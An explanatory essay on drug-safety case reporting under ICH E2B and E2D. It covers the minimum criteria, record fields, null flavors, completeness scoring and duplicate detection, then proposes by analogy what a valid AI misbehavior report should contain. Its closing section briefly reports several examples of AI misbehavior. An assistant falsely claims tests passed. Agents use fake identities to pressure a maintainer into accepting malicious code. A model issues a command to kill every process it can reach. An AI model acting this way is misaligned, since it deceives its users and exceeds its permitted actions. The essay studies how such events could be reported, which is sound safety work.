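# Minimum criteria for a valid AI misbehavior report, on the model of ICH E2B drug-safety reports

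## Drug-safety case reports and the four-part minimum test

Drug regulators keep monitoring a medicine after they approve it, and much of what they learn comes from reports about single patients. A doctor, a pharmacist or the patient notices something harmful after a treatment and tells the manufacturer or the authority. The resulting document is called an individual case safety report (ICSR). It describes an adverse event, or another observation such as an overdose, in one patient at one point in time. A company can submit an ICSR to a regulator only if the report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an event. These four elements are called the minimum criteria, and a report that meets them is called valid.

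Regulators need case reports because pre-approval trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial programme that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰), and the investigators could easily attribute a single case to something else. Trial patients are also usually healthier and less varied than the people who will later take the drug, many of whom will be old, have several illnesses, or take other medicines.

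A single report from ordinary practice seldom proves anything, but when several doctors independently describe the same unusual event after the same drug, safety assessors have a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. To spot one, they need the reports in the same place and in a comparable form. ICH's *Implementation Guide for Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* (2016) lists the routes reports take, including from reporters to companies and authorities, from one company or authority to another, and from authorities to the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centres. If each region used its own format, a case would be harder to send and to reconcile with its copies.

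Drug regulators and the industry agree common technical guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Three of these guidelines cover single cases. E2A, from the mid-1990s, supplies the basic definitions and the rules for urgent reports while a drug is still in trials. E2D adapts those definitions to drugs already on the market and sets out which cases a company reports, how fast, and how it handles them in the meantime. E2B specifies the numbered fields and electronic format of the record. A fourth guideline, E2C, covers the periodic reports in which a company summarises all its safety data on a drug. E2D is now in its first revision, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025).

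### The four criteria

The test appears, with slightly different wording, in E2D(R1) and in the guide to E2B(R3), the third revision of E2B. "AE" stands for adverse event and "ADR" for adverse drug reaction.

| Criterion | E2D(R1) | E2B(R3) guide |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | "An identifiable patient" | "one identifiable patient" |
| Reporter | "At least one identifiable reporter" | "one identifiable reporter" |
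| Product | "At least one suspect or interacting medicinal product" | "one suspect or interacting drug" |
| Event | "At least one AE/ADR", or another observation | "one adverse event/reaction (or outcome)" |

Here, "identifiable" means only that there is enough information to show that a particular person exists, and a set of initials can be enough. An "interacting" product is one the reporter suspects acted together with another medicine, a food or some other substance, and it counts as a suspect product.

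The last row contains the only real disagreement. A letter might say only that a named patient on a certain drug has died. It gives an outcome, death, but no illness or symptom that led to it. This letter meets the minimum as E2B(R3) words it. Under E2D(R1), a company reports a case that contains only an outcome if regional or local rules require it, and not otherwise. The two positions are compatible, since a format that serves every region presumably has to accept such cases for the regions that want them, but the fourth criterion is not applied the same way everywhere.

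E2D(R1) also broadens what can count as the event. Its "other observations" include overdose, misuse, medication error, off-label use, exposure during pregnancy and a drug's failure to work, any of which can occur without harming anyone. Whether an observation without harm requires an ICSR again depends on the region.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) lists the same four items but changes "must" to "should" in the ICH phrase "must have at least these minimum criteria". The change reflects the status of FDA guidance, which is not binding and uses "should" for recommendations. A company's enforceable duties in the United States come from statutes and regulations.

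### Events, reactions and suspicion

An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has had the medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A man who breaks his wrist on an icy step a week after starting a new tablet has had an adverse event. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the medicine, where "response" means that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. If the tablet is known to make people dizzy, the fall may be a reaction.

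How quickly a case must be reported depends on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. E2D uses the list of criteria for seriousness from E2A. An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts the patient at risk of dying at the time, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves a lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Medical judgement can add other important events that might have endangered the patient or needed treatment to prevent one of those results. EMA's text includes convulsions that did not lead to a hospital stay among its examples. The criteria concern consequences rather than intensity, so a severe headache that passes by evening is normally non-serious. Similarly, a mild reaction is not life-threatening merely because a stronger one could have killed the patient.

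Whether an event is expected depends on the product's official labelling in the country concerned. An event is unexpected if the label does not mention it, or if it differs in nature, severity or specificity from what the label describes. A fatal case of a listed reaction is also unexpected, unless the label specifically warns that the reaction can be fatal. If a company is in doubt, it treats the event as unexpected. Because labels differ between countries, the same case can be expected in one country and unexpected in another.

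Reports also differ in how they come about. A report is spontaneous if a health professional or consumer sends it in outside any organised data collection. It is solicited if it comes from planned data collection, such as a trial, a patient registry, a market research survey, or a support programme in which a company's nurses keep in touch with patients. If a newspaper story or lawsuit prompts many reports about one drug, those still count as spontaneous.

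For reporting purposes, a spontaneous report implies that someone suspects the drug, even if the reporter gave no opinion or did not know. E2D(R1) contains no argument for this rule, but the contrast with solicited reports suggests one. People often fall ill without writing to a pharmaceutical company, so someone who does write and names a drug has in effect already connected the drug to the illness. Solicited reports are different. A nurse who telephones every patient in a support programme once a month will hear about colds, sprains and bad backs, and a bad back mentioned in answer to a general question is hardly evidence against the drug. A solicited report therefore needs a causality assessment, and the company submits it only if the reporter or the company considers a link at least a reasonable possibility.

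Medical journal articles fall between the two, since an author may mention many drugs and symptoms without suspecting any connection among them. The company reports a case if the author suspects a product and the case meets the other requirements, but not if the author explicitly rules the product out. If the author doesn't say, the company has to consider for itself whether the product and the symptom are related.

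The presumption of suspicion stops a company from withholding a spontaneous case on the ground that nobody has shown causation. This practical effect may matter more than the psychology behind the presumption. It also adds noise to the reports, because some reporters suspect the wrong thing and others only mean to mention an event.

### Day zero and the reporting clock

A case that passes the four-part test is eligible for submission. Whether the company must submit it depends on regional rules, which are based mostly on seriousness and expectedness. A case that is both serious and unexpected requires an expedited report, due as soon as possible and no later than 15 calendar days after "day zero". Rules for serious but expected cases vary by region. Non-serious cases normally have longer deadlines in regions that require them as ICSRs.

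Day zero is the date on which anyone working for the company, including outside contractors, first has enough information to tell that the case meets the minimum criteria. Suppose a pharmacist calls a sales representative on 2 March to report liver failure after a patient took one of the company's drugs, but gives no details about the patient. The clock does not start, because the case lacks an identifiable patient. On 9 March, the pharmacist says in a follow-up call that the patient was a 54-year-old woman. The case now has all four elements, so 9 March is day zero, and if the label does not mention liver failure, the report is due by 24 March. The deadline is the same even if the company's safety department first hears of the conversation on 16 March.

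When the reporting clock starts varies slightly with the source. On a company's own website, it starts when someone posts enough information, whether or not anyone at the company has read it, so companies have to screen their sites often enough to meet the deadline. On an outside site that the company is studying in a planned way, the clock starts when the reviewer spots the event and has enough information to apply the test. New medical information about a case already submitted starts a new clock for the follow-up report, but a correction the company makes after checking its own files does not.

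A case that fails the test stays with the company, which must exercise "due diligence", in EMA's words, to collect the missing information. The company documents each attempt and gives priority to cases that are serious and unexpected. The minimum criteria apply only to reports of single cases, and some important safety findings are not single cases. An animal study suggesting that a drug causes cancer, for example, has no patient to report. Under E2D(R1), the company communicates such a finding to the authorities as soon as possible by a separate route.

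### What validity leaves open

The E2B guide uses the term "valid", whereas E2D(R1) uses "eligible for submission", which better describes what the test establishes.

Suppose the maker of Tarvolin, an imaginary blood-pressure tablet, receives an email that reads "Took Tarvolin, felt dizzy. J.K." The report is valid because it contains all four required elements. J.K. is both the patient and the reporter, Tarvolin is the suspect product, and dizziness is the event. Under the E2B guide, initials can identify a patient or a reporter, and one person may fill both roles.

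The email is also nearly uninformative. An assessor would want to know J.K.'s age, the dose, what else J.K. was taking, whether the dizziness began before or after the first tablet, and whether it went away. ICH describes complete information as desirable and the minimum as always required, and a report that meets the minimum can be far from complete. On the facts given, the dizziness is not serious, so the 15-day deadline for serious and unexpected cases does not apply. Nobody has checked that J.K. ever took the tablet. Identifiability concerns only whether a real person is behind the report. This helps prevent invented cases and double counting and makes follow-up possible, but it does not show that the account is true. The dizziness may also have had another cause, such as a skipped meal. The email counts as a suspected reaction only because J.K. sent it unprompted.

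A serious and credible report can also fail the test. Suppose a hospital consultant writes to the same company that several patients on her ward developed liver failure after starting Tarvolin, and that she can find no other explanation. Her letter may well be true, the events are serious, and she makes a far better causal case than J.K.'s email does. But the letter is not yet a valid report, because it doesn't link the liver failure to any particular patient. Before the company can create any ICSRs, it has to ask her for a detail as simple as each patient's age or sex. Anyone who took "valid" to mean "worth attention" would wrongly rank J.K.'s email above her letter.

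The four-part minimum is probably not too low for the reports' purpose. A company can fill out a thin report afterwards, and a hundred emails like J.K.'s in Tarvolin's first month on the market would be worth knowing about. A form that demanded doses, dates and a medical history at first contact would deter many people from reporting. The four elements are roughly what an assessor needs in order to ask whether this product did this to this person, and to have someone to ask. The low bar does limit what anyone can conclude from the totals. The number of reports about a drug depends on how many people took it and how many of those harmed reported it, so it is not a rate of harm.

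### When the rules took effect

The test has changed less than the guidelines that contain it. ICH endorsed the first E2B guideline in July 1997 and the original E2D, *Post-Approval Safety Data Management*, in November 2003. The original E2D already had a section headed "Minimum Criteria for Reporting" among its reporting standards. E2D(R1) moves the criteria earlier, into the section that defines the ICSR.

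ICH agreed the E2B(R3) guide in November 2012, and it came out in April 2013. The European edition, EMA's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013), took effect in July 2013. ICH issued a corrected version of the guide in November 2016.

ICH's regulatory members agreed E2D(R1) on 15 September 2025. They revised the guideline largely because safety information was coming from new sources; EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) mentions social media, market research and patient support programmes. The revision took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026, and companies had until 18 September to change their procedures. E2D(R1) leaves some matters to regional rules, which for the EU are in Module VI of its guidance on good pharmacovigilance practice (pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm).

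In the United States, FDA issued its version of E2D(R1) in March 2026 as non-binding guidance, but the reporting format is mandatory. Under FDA's *E2B(R3) Data Standards; Regional Data Elements and Implementation Schedule*, companies have had to use E2B(R3) for post-marketing individual case safety reports (ICSRs) since 1 October 2026. FDA stopped accepting the older E2B(R2) format the day before, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format*.

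When ICH agrees on a text, it recommends it to the regional regulators, each of which must then put it into force. Japan did this for the earlier texts by ministerial notice. The health ministry (厚生労働省) circulated the original E2D in March 2005 in *承認後の安全性情報の取扱い* ("Handling of post-approval safety information") and issued a notice on reporting under the E2B(R3) guide in September 2013. Japan's adoption of E2D(R1) is unconfirmed.

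### Why AI policy looks to drug safety

Testing can miss rare harms in AI as well, because a developer tests a model under a limited range of conditions and the public then uses it in ways nobody tried. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, has a chapter on adverse event reporting for the most capable AI models. Its precedents include the American drug and vaccine databases, along with aviation and cybersecurity. Bommasani and colleagues like this kind of reporting because regulators can learn of new kinds of harm without having listed them beforehand. They favour combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They also acknowledge that people under-report even where the law requires reports, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests, and they advise starting with a tightly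 defined set of harms so that useful reports are not lost among irrelevant ones. That advice differs somewhat from the drug model, whose minimum test restricts the form of a report but hardly restricts the kind of harm. Bommasani and colleagues say that the designer of an AI reporting system would have to decide what information each report must contain, but they do not list it. The four drug criteria are a natural starting point for that list, although applying them to AI is an argument by analogy and not an adopted standard.

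## The E2B(R3) record and what it holds beyond the minimum

J.K.'s email about Tarvolin is a valid report with only four facts. The electronic record used to send it to a regulator would have well over a hundred numbered fields, most of them optional. Some fields help an assessor judge the case, and others distinguish it from other cases in a database. A comparable report about an AI model would presumably need counterparts for many of these fields, not only for the four criteria.

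### The ten blocks

ICH divides the record into ten blocks. In the field numbers, "i" stands for the number of the event, "k" for the number of the drug, and "r" for the number of any other item that can repeat. If a patient had two events, for example, the first event's start date goes in E.1.4 and the second's in E.2.4.

| Block | Number per case | Contents | Some of the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
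| C.1 Case identification | 1 | The case's numbers, dates and type | Type of report, such as spontaneous (C.1.3); whether the case meets local criteria for an expedited report (C.1.7) |
| C.2.r Primary sources | 1 or more | The people who supplied the facts | Country (C.2.r.3); qualification, such as physician, lawyer or consumer (C.2.r.4) |
| C.3 Sender | 1 | The organisation transmitting the case | Sender type (C.3.1); organisation (C.3.2) |
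| C.4.r Literature | 0 or more | Published articles that describe the case | Citation (C.4.r.1); copy of the article (C.4.r.2) |
| C.5 Study | 0 or 1 | The study in which the event occurred | Study name (C.5.2); study type (C.5.4) |
| D Patient | 1 | The person who had the event, with relevant history | Age at onset (D.2.2); sex (D.5); medical history (D.7) |
| E.i Events | 1 or more | What happened to the patient | The reporter's own words (E.i.1); medical code (E.i.2.1b); outcome (E.i.7) |
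| F.r Test results | 0 or more | Tests to diagnose the event or exclude another cause | Result (F.r.3); upper limit of normal (F.r.5) |
| G.k Drugs | 1 or more | Suspect drugs and others the patient was taking | Role in the case (G.k.1); dosage (G.k.4.r); action taken (G.k.8) |
| H Narrative | 1 | The case in prose, with comments | Narrative (H.1); reporter's comments (H.2); sender's comments (H.4) |

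Blocks C.2.r, D, E.i and G.k correspond to the four minimum criteria. The entry for C.5 required a choice between two ICH diagrams. The overview diagram allows any number of study blocks, but the block's own diagram allows at most one. A limit of one seems more likely to be right, since a case normally arises in a single study.

The event block keeps the reporter's words separate from the sender's interpretation of them. The sender records the original phrase, translates it into English if necessary, and then picks the closest term from MedDRA, ICH's coded dictionary of medical terms. If the sender picks a poor term, a later reader can see the original words and correct the code. The drug block excludes medicines that the patient took to treat the reaction, as ICH (2025) points out in its training slides.

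The table follows version 5.02 of the guide, from November 2016. The guide comes in a package with code lists, technical files and examples, and ICH's March 2022 package still contained version 5.02. In October 2023 ICH merged many of its published answers to implementers' questions into the package, according to the July 2025 edition of those questions and answers (ICH, 2025). Another updated package followed on 15 January 2026, along with a paper on how E2B(R3) fits the revised E2D. According to RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026), a notice from a professional association for research quality, these documents give practical support and do not change the guidelines themselves.

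### One case in fields and in prose

The pharmacist's report of liver failure in a 54-year-old woman, for which the clock started on 9 March, shows what goes in the fields and what goes in the narrative. Suppose the year is 2026, the drug was Tarvolin, and its maker is an imaginary company called Norvane. The woman had also taken Belcillin, an imaginary antibiotic, and had developed a rash. The table leaves out many fields, including the MedDRA codes, and spells out some entries that the real record stores as numbers. The last column, read from top to bottom, is the narrative.

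| Fields | Structured entry | Narrative (H.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Case number (C.1.1, C.1.8.1) | FR-NORVANE-00417 | |
| Date first received (C.1.4) | 20260309 | A hospital pharmacist in Lyon called on 2 March and gave the patient's age and sex on 9 March. |
| Reporter's family name, country, qualification (C.2.1) | MSK; FR; pharmacist | |
| Patient's initials, age, sex (D.1, D.2.2, D.5) | MSK; 54 years; female | The patient is a 54-year-old woman. |
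| History: condition, start date, continuing (D.7.1.1) | Gallstones; ASKU; NASK | She has had gallstones but could not remember since when. |
| First drug (G.1) | Suspect; Tarvolin 10 mg daily; 20260110 to 20260227; withdrawn | She began Tarvolin for high blood pressure on 10 January. |
| Second drug (G.2) | Suspect; Belcillin 500 mg three times daily; 20260210 to 20260217; dose not changed | On 10 February she began a week of Belcillin for a chest infection. |
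| Second event (E.2) | "Itchy rash"; 202602; not serious; recovered | An itchy rash appeared midway through the week. She finished the course and the rash faded. |
| First event (E.1) | "Acute liver failure"; 20260227; life-threatening, hospitalisation; recovering | On 27 February the hospital admitted her with acute liver failure and stopped Tarvolin. She is recovering. |
| Tests (F.1, F.2) | Alanine aminotransferase 1,240 U/L, upper limit 35; hepatitis B negative | A liver enzyme was about 35 times the upper limit of normal, and a blood test found no hepatitis B. |

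The fields make the record searchable by computer. An analyst can search a database for every woman over 50 whose liver failed within 60 days of her first Tarvolin tablet, and find this case without anyone reading the French or English text. The narrative holds the order of events and the details that have no field of their own.

The two columns also differ in what they can record about Belcillin. The record has only one "action taken" entry per drug, and ICH ties that entry to the time the reaction began. The patient finished the course after the rash began, so "dose not changed" is right for the rash. She was no longer taking Belcillin when her liver failed, so no single entry is right for both events, and the explanation has to go in the narrative.

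The date of the rash includes only the year and month. E.i.4 accepts a year alone, although ICH asks for as much precision as the sender has. MSK, ASKU and NASK are codes for missing information.

### Administrative fields that every report needs

The four criteria are not enough to process a report. In section 3.3.2 of the guide, ICH lists the administrative items that a sender should also supply:

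- the sender's own unique number for the case (C.1.1);
- the type of report (C.1.3);
- the date of the most recent information (C.1.5);
- whether the case meets the local criteria for an expedited report (C.1.7);
- the worldwide unique case identification (C.1.8);
- the reporter's country (C.2.r.3);
- the sender's organisation (C.3.2);
- if the report comes from a study, the type of study (C.5.4).

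These items have almost no medical content. They let the receiver number and date the case and decide who must handle it and how fast. The answer in C.1.7 depends on the sender's local rules, and ICH warns that it may not apply to receivers in other countries.

The field definitions also require, among other things, the date and time of the message, the date the sender first received the case, and a MedDRA code and outcome for each event. In many of these fields, a sender who lacks the answer can say so. For instance, the outcome can be "unknown", and a regulator forwarding someone else's case can enter the case's type as "not available to sender".

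The 2016 guide makes no such exception for the reporter's country. J.K. did not mention a country, so although the email meets the minimum criteria, the company must settle on one before sending the report as an E2B(R3) message. The company would presumably ask J.K. or infer the country from the office that received the email. The country supplies the first two letters of the case number and determines where the case counts as domestic and where as foreign.

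### Null flavors: why a field is empty

An empty field on a paper form may mean that the patient didn't know the answer or that the person filling in the form skipped the question. E2B(R3) lets the sender enter a code for why a field is empty, which its predecessor, E2B(R2), did not (ICH, 2026). The codes, called "null flavors", come from HL7, a family of standards for exchanging health data.

| Code | Name | Meaning | Example |
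|---|---|---|---|
| NI | No information | The receiver can infer nothing from the gap; this is the default | A seriousness criterion that does not apply to the event |
| MSK | Masked | The sender has the information but withholds it for privacy, security or another reason | The patient's initials, where the law forbids sharing them |
| UNK | Unknown | A proper value exists, but the sender does not know it | The profession of someone who wrote in without giving it |
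| NA | Not applicable | No proper value exists in this context | The last menstrual period of a man |
| ASKU | Asked but unknown | Someone looked for the information and did not find it | A date the patient could not remember |
| NASK | Not asked | Nobody looked for the information | A question left out of a telephone call |

The woman's gallstones show why the last two need separate codes. A stone that blocks the bile duct can damage the liver, so an assessor will want to know whether she still has any. "Continuing" is coded NASK, which means one telephone call to the hospital might settle the question. The start date is coded ASKU, so asking her again would probably be a waste of time. If both fields were blank, the assessor could not tell which one to pursue.

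The distinction also helps with large numbers of reports. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reports of liver damage lack the patient's alcohol consumption. If most of those gaps are NASK, the company can add a question to its telephone script. If most are ASKU, patients do not know or will not say, and a better script may not help much.

Senders also have to distinguish an unknown answer from a negative one. They write "None" in D.7.2 if the patient has no relevant medical history, but enter UNK if nobody has documented it. They should use MSK, which marks masked information, with care because it reveals that the information exists, and ICH notes that this alone could breach confidentiality.

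Each field has its own list of allowed codes. ICH confirms in the questions and answers that even NI, the most general code, is acceptable only where the list includes it. The guide's example for "not applicable" is a man's last menstrual period, but that field allows only MSK. Since the field is optional, the sender can leave it out of a man's case.

A more important gap is that a sender cannot enter "false" for any of an event's six seriousness criteria, which accept only "true" or NI. The life-threatening field therefore looks the same whether a doctor decided that the event did not threaten the patient's life or nobody considered the matter. Another field, E.i.3.1, can record that the event as a whole was not serious, but it is optional.

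### The drug-event matrix

The woman in the Norvane case took two suspect drugs and had two events, so there are four possible causal links. E2B(R3) has a matrix, G.k.9.i, with room for a separate entry for each pair of drug and event. A single verdict on the whole case would not distinguish between the four links.

An entry sits inside the drug's block and points to one of the events. It can hold the time from the first and last doses to the start of the event, and whether the event came back when the patient took the drug again. It can also hold any number of causality assessments, each with its source, its method and its result. In the Norvane case, the entries might look like this:

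| Drug and event | First dose to event | Pharmacist's assessment | Norvane's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvolin, liver failure | 48 days | Possible | Possible |
| Tarvolin, rash | About 5 weeks | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Belcillin, liver failure | 17 days | Unlikely | Possible |
| Belcillin, rash | A few days | Probable | Probable |

The two assessors agree about the rash but not about whether Belcillin could have harmed the liver. Norvane has an obvious interest in a second explanation for the liver failure, though it may be right. Because the record labels each opinion with its source, a regulator can weigh both and add its own without erasing either.

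The method matters because assessors have no common scale. When an implementer asked whether a company should treat a regulator's assessment as at least "possible", ICH replied that "possible" has no universally accepted definition and that the company and the receiver should define their method. One assessor may therefore call a link "possible" that another would call "unlikely". The matrix records such disagreements but does not resolve them.

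E2B(R3) also records seriousness, confirmation by a health professional, and the country of occurrence separately for each event. ICH lists these among the items that E2B(R2) applied to the case as a whole. Under the older version, an analyst counting serious rashes could easily have included this woman's harmless one, because her liver failure made the whole case serious.

### Case identity over time

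A case can pass through several organisations and change several times, so the record must show that all the versions describe the same patient and events. When Norvane creates the first electronic report, it enters FR-NORVANE-00417 both as its own case number (C.1.1) and as the worldwide unique number (C.1.8.1). The number consists of the reporter's country, the organisation and the organisation's report number.

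Suppose the French regulator then forwards the case to another authority. The regulator puts its own number, say FR-REG-88123, in C.1.1, adds Norvane's number to the list of other identifiers in C.1.9, and leaves C.1.8.1 unchanged. If the second authority forwards the case again, it puts a third number in C.1.1 and adds FR-REG-88123 to the list. All three messages still have FR-NORVANE-00417 as the worldwide number, so any database that receives more than one of them can match them. The worldwide number stays the same even if another company buys Norvane and changes Norvane's own number for the case.

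Each version also has a creation time, precise to the second (C.1.2). If two messages have the same worldwide number, the one with the later creation time is the current version.

ICH distinguishes between several reasons for sending a new version of a report. If the hospital sends Norvane a biopsy result on 2 April, Norvane transmits a follow-up report and changes the date of most recent information (C.1.5) to 2 April. If one of Norvane's own doctors notices that a colleague chose the wrong code for the rash, Norvane sends an amendment. It marks the report as amended in C.1.11, gives the reason, and leaves C.1.5 unchanged because nobody outside the company has supplied new information. This lets receivers distinguish new evidence from the company's own revisions.

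A company nullifies a case that is void, for example because the whole report was a mistake. Norvane would send a message with the same numbers, mark it as a nullification and give the reason. If it later had to submit the case again, it would need new numbers. If follow-up information shows that an event was not serious, ICH tells the company to update the report instead of nullifying it.

The sender uses C.1.10 to link cases that are distinct but related. If a mother has pre-eclampsia and her baby is born with a club foot, the sender creates two reports and enters the number of each in the other. The sender can also link cases of siblings who took the same drug, or several similar cases from one reporter. The sender explains the link in its comments (H.4).

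A sender that passes on a case without new information may not omit or change the medical information it received. It may update its own details, the case dates and its answer on expedited reporting. It may also revise the English translations, use a newer version of MedDRA, and change the causality assessments, the sender's diagnosis and comments, and the seriousness criteria. Apart from the administrative items, nearly all of these are interpretation. A regulator may disagree with Norvane about whether Tarvolin caused the liver failure, but it may not alter the enzyme result or the date of the patient's first tablet.

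### How complete the reports are

A format with room for all this detail doesn't guarantee that anyone supplies it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of case reports, and measures their completeness with a score called vigiGrade. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2014) set out the method in *vigiGrade*. The score starts at 1 and falls by a fixed proportion for each of ten kinds of information that is missing:

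C = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Each penalty p is zero if the information is present. If the information is missing, p is 0.5 for the time from first dose to event, 0.3 for each of the patient's age, the patient's sex, the reason for treatment and the outcome, and 0.1 for each of the dose, the country, the type of reporter, the type of report and free-text comments. An imprecise time from first dose to event gets a smaller penalty than a missing one. If a report has several drug-event pairs, the final score is the average over the pairs.

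A report counts as well documented if it scores above 0.8. A report that lacks any of the five heavier items fails, but one that lacks only two of the lighter ones still passes, because the penalties multiply to give 0.81. J.K.'s email is a valid report, but it lacks all five heavier items as well as the dose and the country, so its score is 0.5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.9², or about 0.1.

Bergvall and colleagues applied the score to reports that entered VigiBase between 2007 and January 2012. About 430,000 of them, or 13%, were well documented, and the median score was 0.41. Among reports from doctors, 24% were well documented, against 4% of those from consumers and other people outside the health professions. The share was 11% for reports in the E2B format of the time and 22% for those in an older, simpler format. Different countries and organisations used the two formats, so the comparison does not show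 that E2B makes reports less detailed, but it does show that a more detailed format was not enough to produce more detailed reports.

The score mainly counts what is in the structured fields, so a sender who puts everything in the narrative gets a low score. It doesn't measure whether a report is true or how strongly it supports a causal link. The figures also predate E2B(R3).

### Duplicates

The worldwide number identifies copies of one electronic report, but it does not link independent reports of the same event. If the woman's liver specialist also writes to the French regulator, the regulator will create a second case with a different worldwide number, and nothing in either record will connect the two. Duplicates also arise when several companies each find their own product in one case published in a journal and report it separately. Duplicates can make a coincidence look like a signal,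 particularly when the event is rare.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre looks for such pairs with a program called vigiMatch, which compares the drugs, events, patient's age and sex, country and date of onset in two reports. Each match raises the pair's score and each mismatch lowers it. A match on a rare detail counts for more than a match on a common one, since two reports of an unusual drug are more likely to describe the same patient than two reports about women. The program flags pairs that score above a threshold, and people check them.

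*Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports* (Tregunno, Fink and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010. The method flagged 2.5% of the reports that had enough information to compare, and 11% of those from the literature. National drug-safety centres reviewed the flagged reports from their own countries. They judged 86% of the British reports to be confirmed or likely duplicates, compared with 64% of the Danish and 33% of the Spanish. The centres had already been screening for duplicates, but 60% of the confirmed duplicates in Britain and 89% of those in Spain were new to them.

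The true rate of duplication in VigiBase could be higher or lower than 2.5%, because some flagged pairs were false alarms and the program could not assess the reports with the least information. If J.K. also told a pharmacist about the dizziness, and the pharmacist sent in her own report, the email would contain almost nothing to match the two reports on.

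## The identifiable patient, and what an AI report could count instead

J.K.'s email about Tarvolin identifies a patient with only a pair of initials. In EMA's text of E2D(R1), any one descriptor is enough to show that a specific patient exists, whether it is a name, initials, a date of birth, an age, a sex, a gestational age or a patient number. An age category also counts, so "an elderly patient" is identifiable even though nobody could find the person from those words.

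A doctor's letter that begins "Twenty patients experienced" contains no case yet, because a head count is not a descriptor. If the doctor then supplies ages for twelve of the patients, the company has twelve cases. A username on a social media site is not enough either, because it does not show that a real person is behind the account.

The patient criterion guards against invented reports and duplicates and makes follow-up possible. It also sets what counts as one case, because an ICSR covers one patient. Two patients with liver failure are two cases, while one patient with liver failure and a rash is one case with two events. A vague descriptor such as "an elderly patient" is enough to count one case, but it is weak evidence that anyone fell ill and almost useless for spotting a duplicate.

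### Three candidates for an AI report

When an AI model misbehaves there is usually no patient, so a report must either replace that element or omit it. The obvious replacement is the person the model harmed. Another is the episode, meaning one bounded run or conversation in which the model acted. If the element is omitted, any report with a reporter, a model and an event would be accepted.

The argument for the episode has four premises:

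1. Something in the report has to show that a particular occurrence took place, fix what counts as one case, and help people match duplicates.
2. People should be able to report misbehavior that harmed nobody.
3. A report of harmless misbehavior cannot identify a person harmed.
4. Any report of misbehavior can identify an episode, and the episode can serve the purposes in premise 1.

If all four hold, a valid report should identify an episode, and the sender should fill in the fields about people harmed only if there were any. This is an argument by analogy with drug safety and is not part of any adopted standard. Its most doubtful steps are the claims that harmless misbehavior belongs in the system and that episodes are distinct enough to count.

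### Misbehavior without a victim

Misbehavior here means conduct that departs from what the model's developer, deployer or user intended or permitted, whether or not harm followed. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to run her tests. The assistant replies that they all passed, but it never ran them. She notices at once, runs them herself and loses two minutes. The model deceived its user, and its developer would want to know, but calling the programmer a victim would be an exaggeration.

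The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more serious example, a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. A rule that required an injured person would therefore have excluded the incident.

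Under that rule, the maintainer could count as a victim because the agent tried to manipulate a real person, but only if "harmed" meant little more than "involved". Even that reading would not cover an example in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). While OpenAI was replaying earlier internal sessions to test new safeguards, a model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out and had no effect, and nobody outside the company was involved.

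Drug-safety reporting has an exception for events of this kind. Suppose a pharmacist picks up Belcillin instead of Tarvolin because the boxes look alike, and a nurse notices before anyone takes it. There is no patient to identify, but the next mix-up might reach one. Where regional rules require companies to report such a near miss, E2D(R1) requires the other three criteria but not an identifiable patient.

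The exception covers only intercepted medication errors, and only in regions that ask for reports of them, so it does not show that drug regulators consider the patient dispensable in general. But it shows that a single-case report does not need a victim when there is something to learn from the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

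Some AI monitoring uses harm as a dividing line. When OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published findings on deceptive models in 2025, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents still recorded the news, but as a "hazard". Its entry, OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), explains that no actual harm had occurred in real-world use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, goes further and counts near harm as an incident. Developers can also report behavior before it harms anyone. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Several laws set thresholds of harm for when reporting is legally required, which is a separate question from whether a report is complete enough to use.

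### Why an event alone is not enough

The near-miss exception might seem to be a reason not to require a counterpart to the patient in AI reports. If a drug report can sometimes consist of only a reporter, a product and an event, perhaps an AI report always could.

An AI event is easy to describe without referring to any particular occurrence. Suppose a user writes, "Your model lies about test results." There is a reporter, a model and a kind of event, but the user may have seen this once, seen it every day for a month, or read about it on a forum. If a second user sends the same sentence, nobody can tell whether there are two cases. The message has the same defect as the letter about twenty patients. The intercepted box of Belcillin is different, because the mix-up happened in one pharmacy on one day.

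The event criterion could instead accept only events with a date and a place. That would work, but it would amount to requiring an episode under another heading. A separate criterion is probably better because people tend to supply what a form asks for.

### Identifying an episode

The best evidence of an episode is a session or run identifier with a date and a log, because the developer can then look up the run, confirm that it happened and read what the model did. Chatbot users often have no identifier, and requiring one would exclude many of the people best placed to notice misbehavior. A date alone is too vague for a product with millions of conversations a day. A date with an excerpt from the exchange seems a reasonable substitute, and it would be more specific than "an elderly patient".

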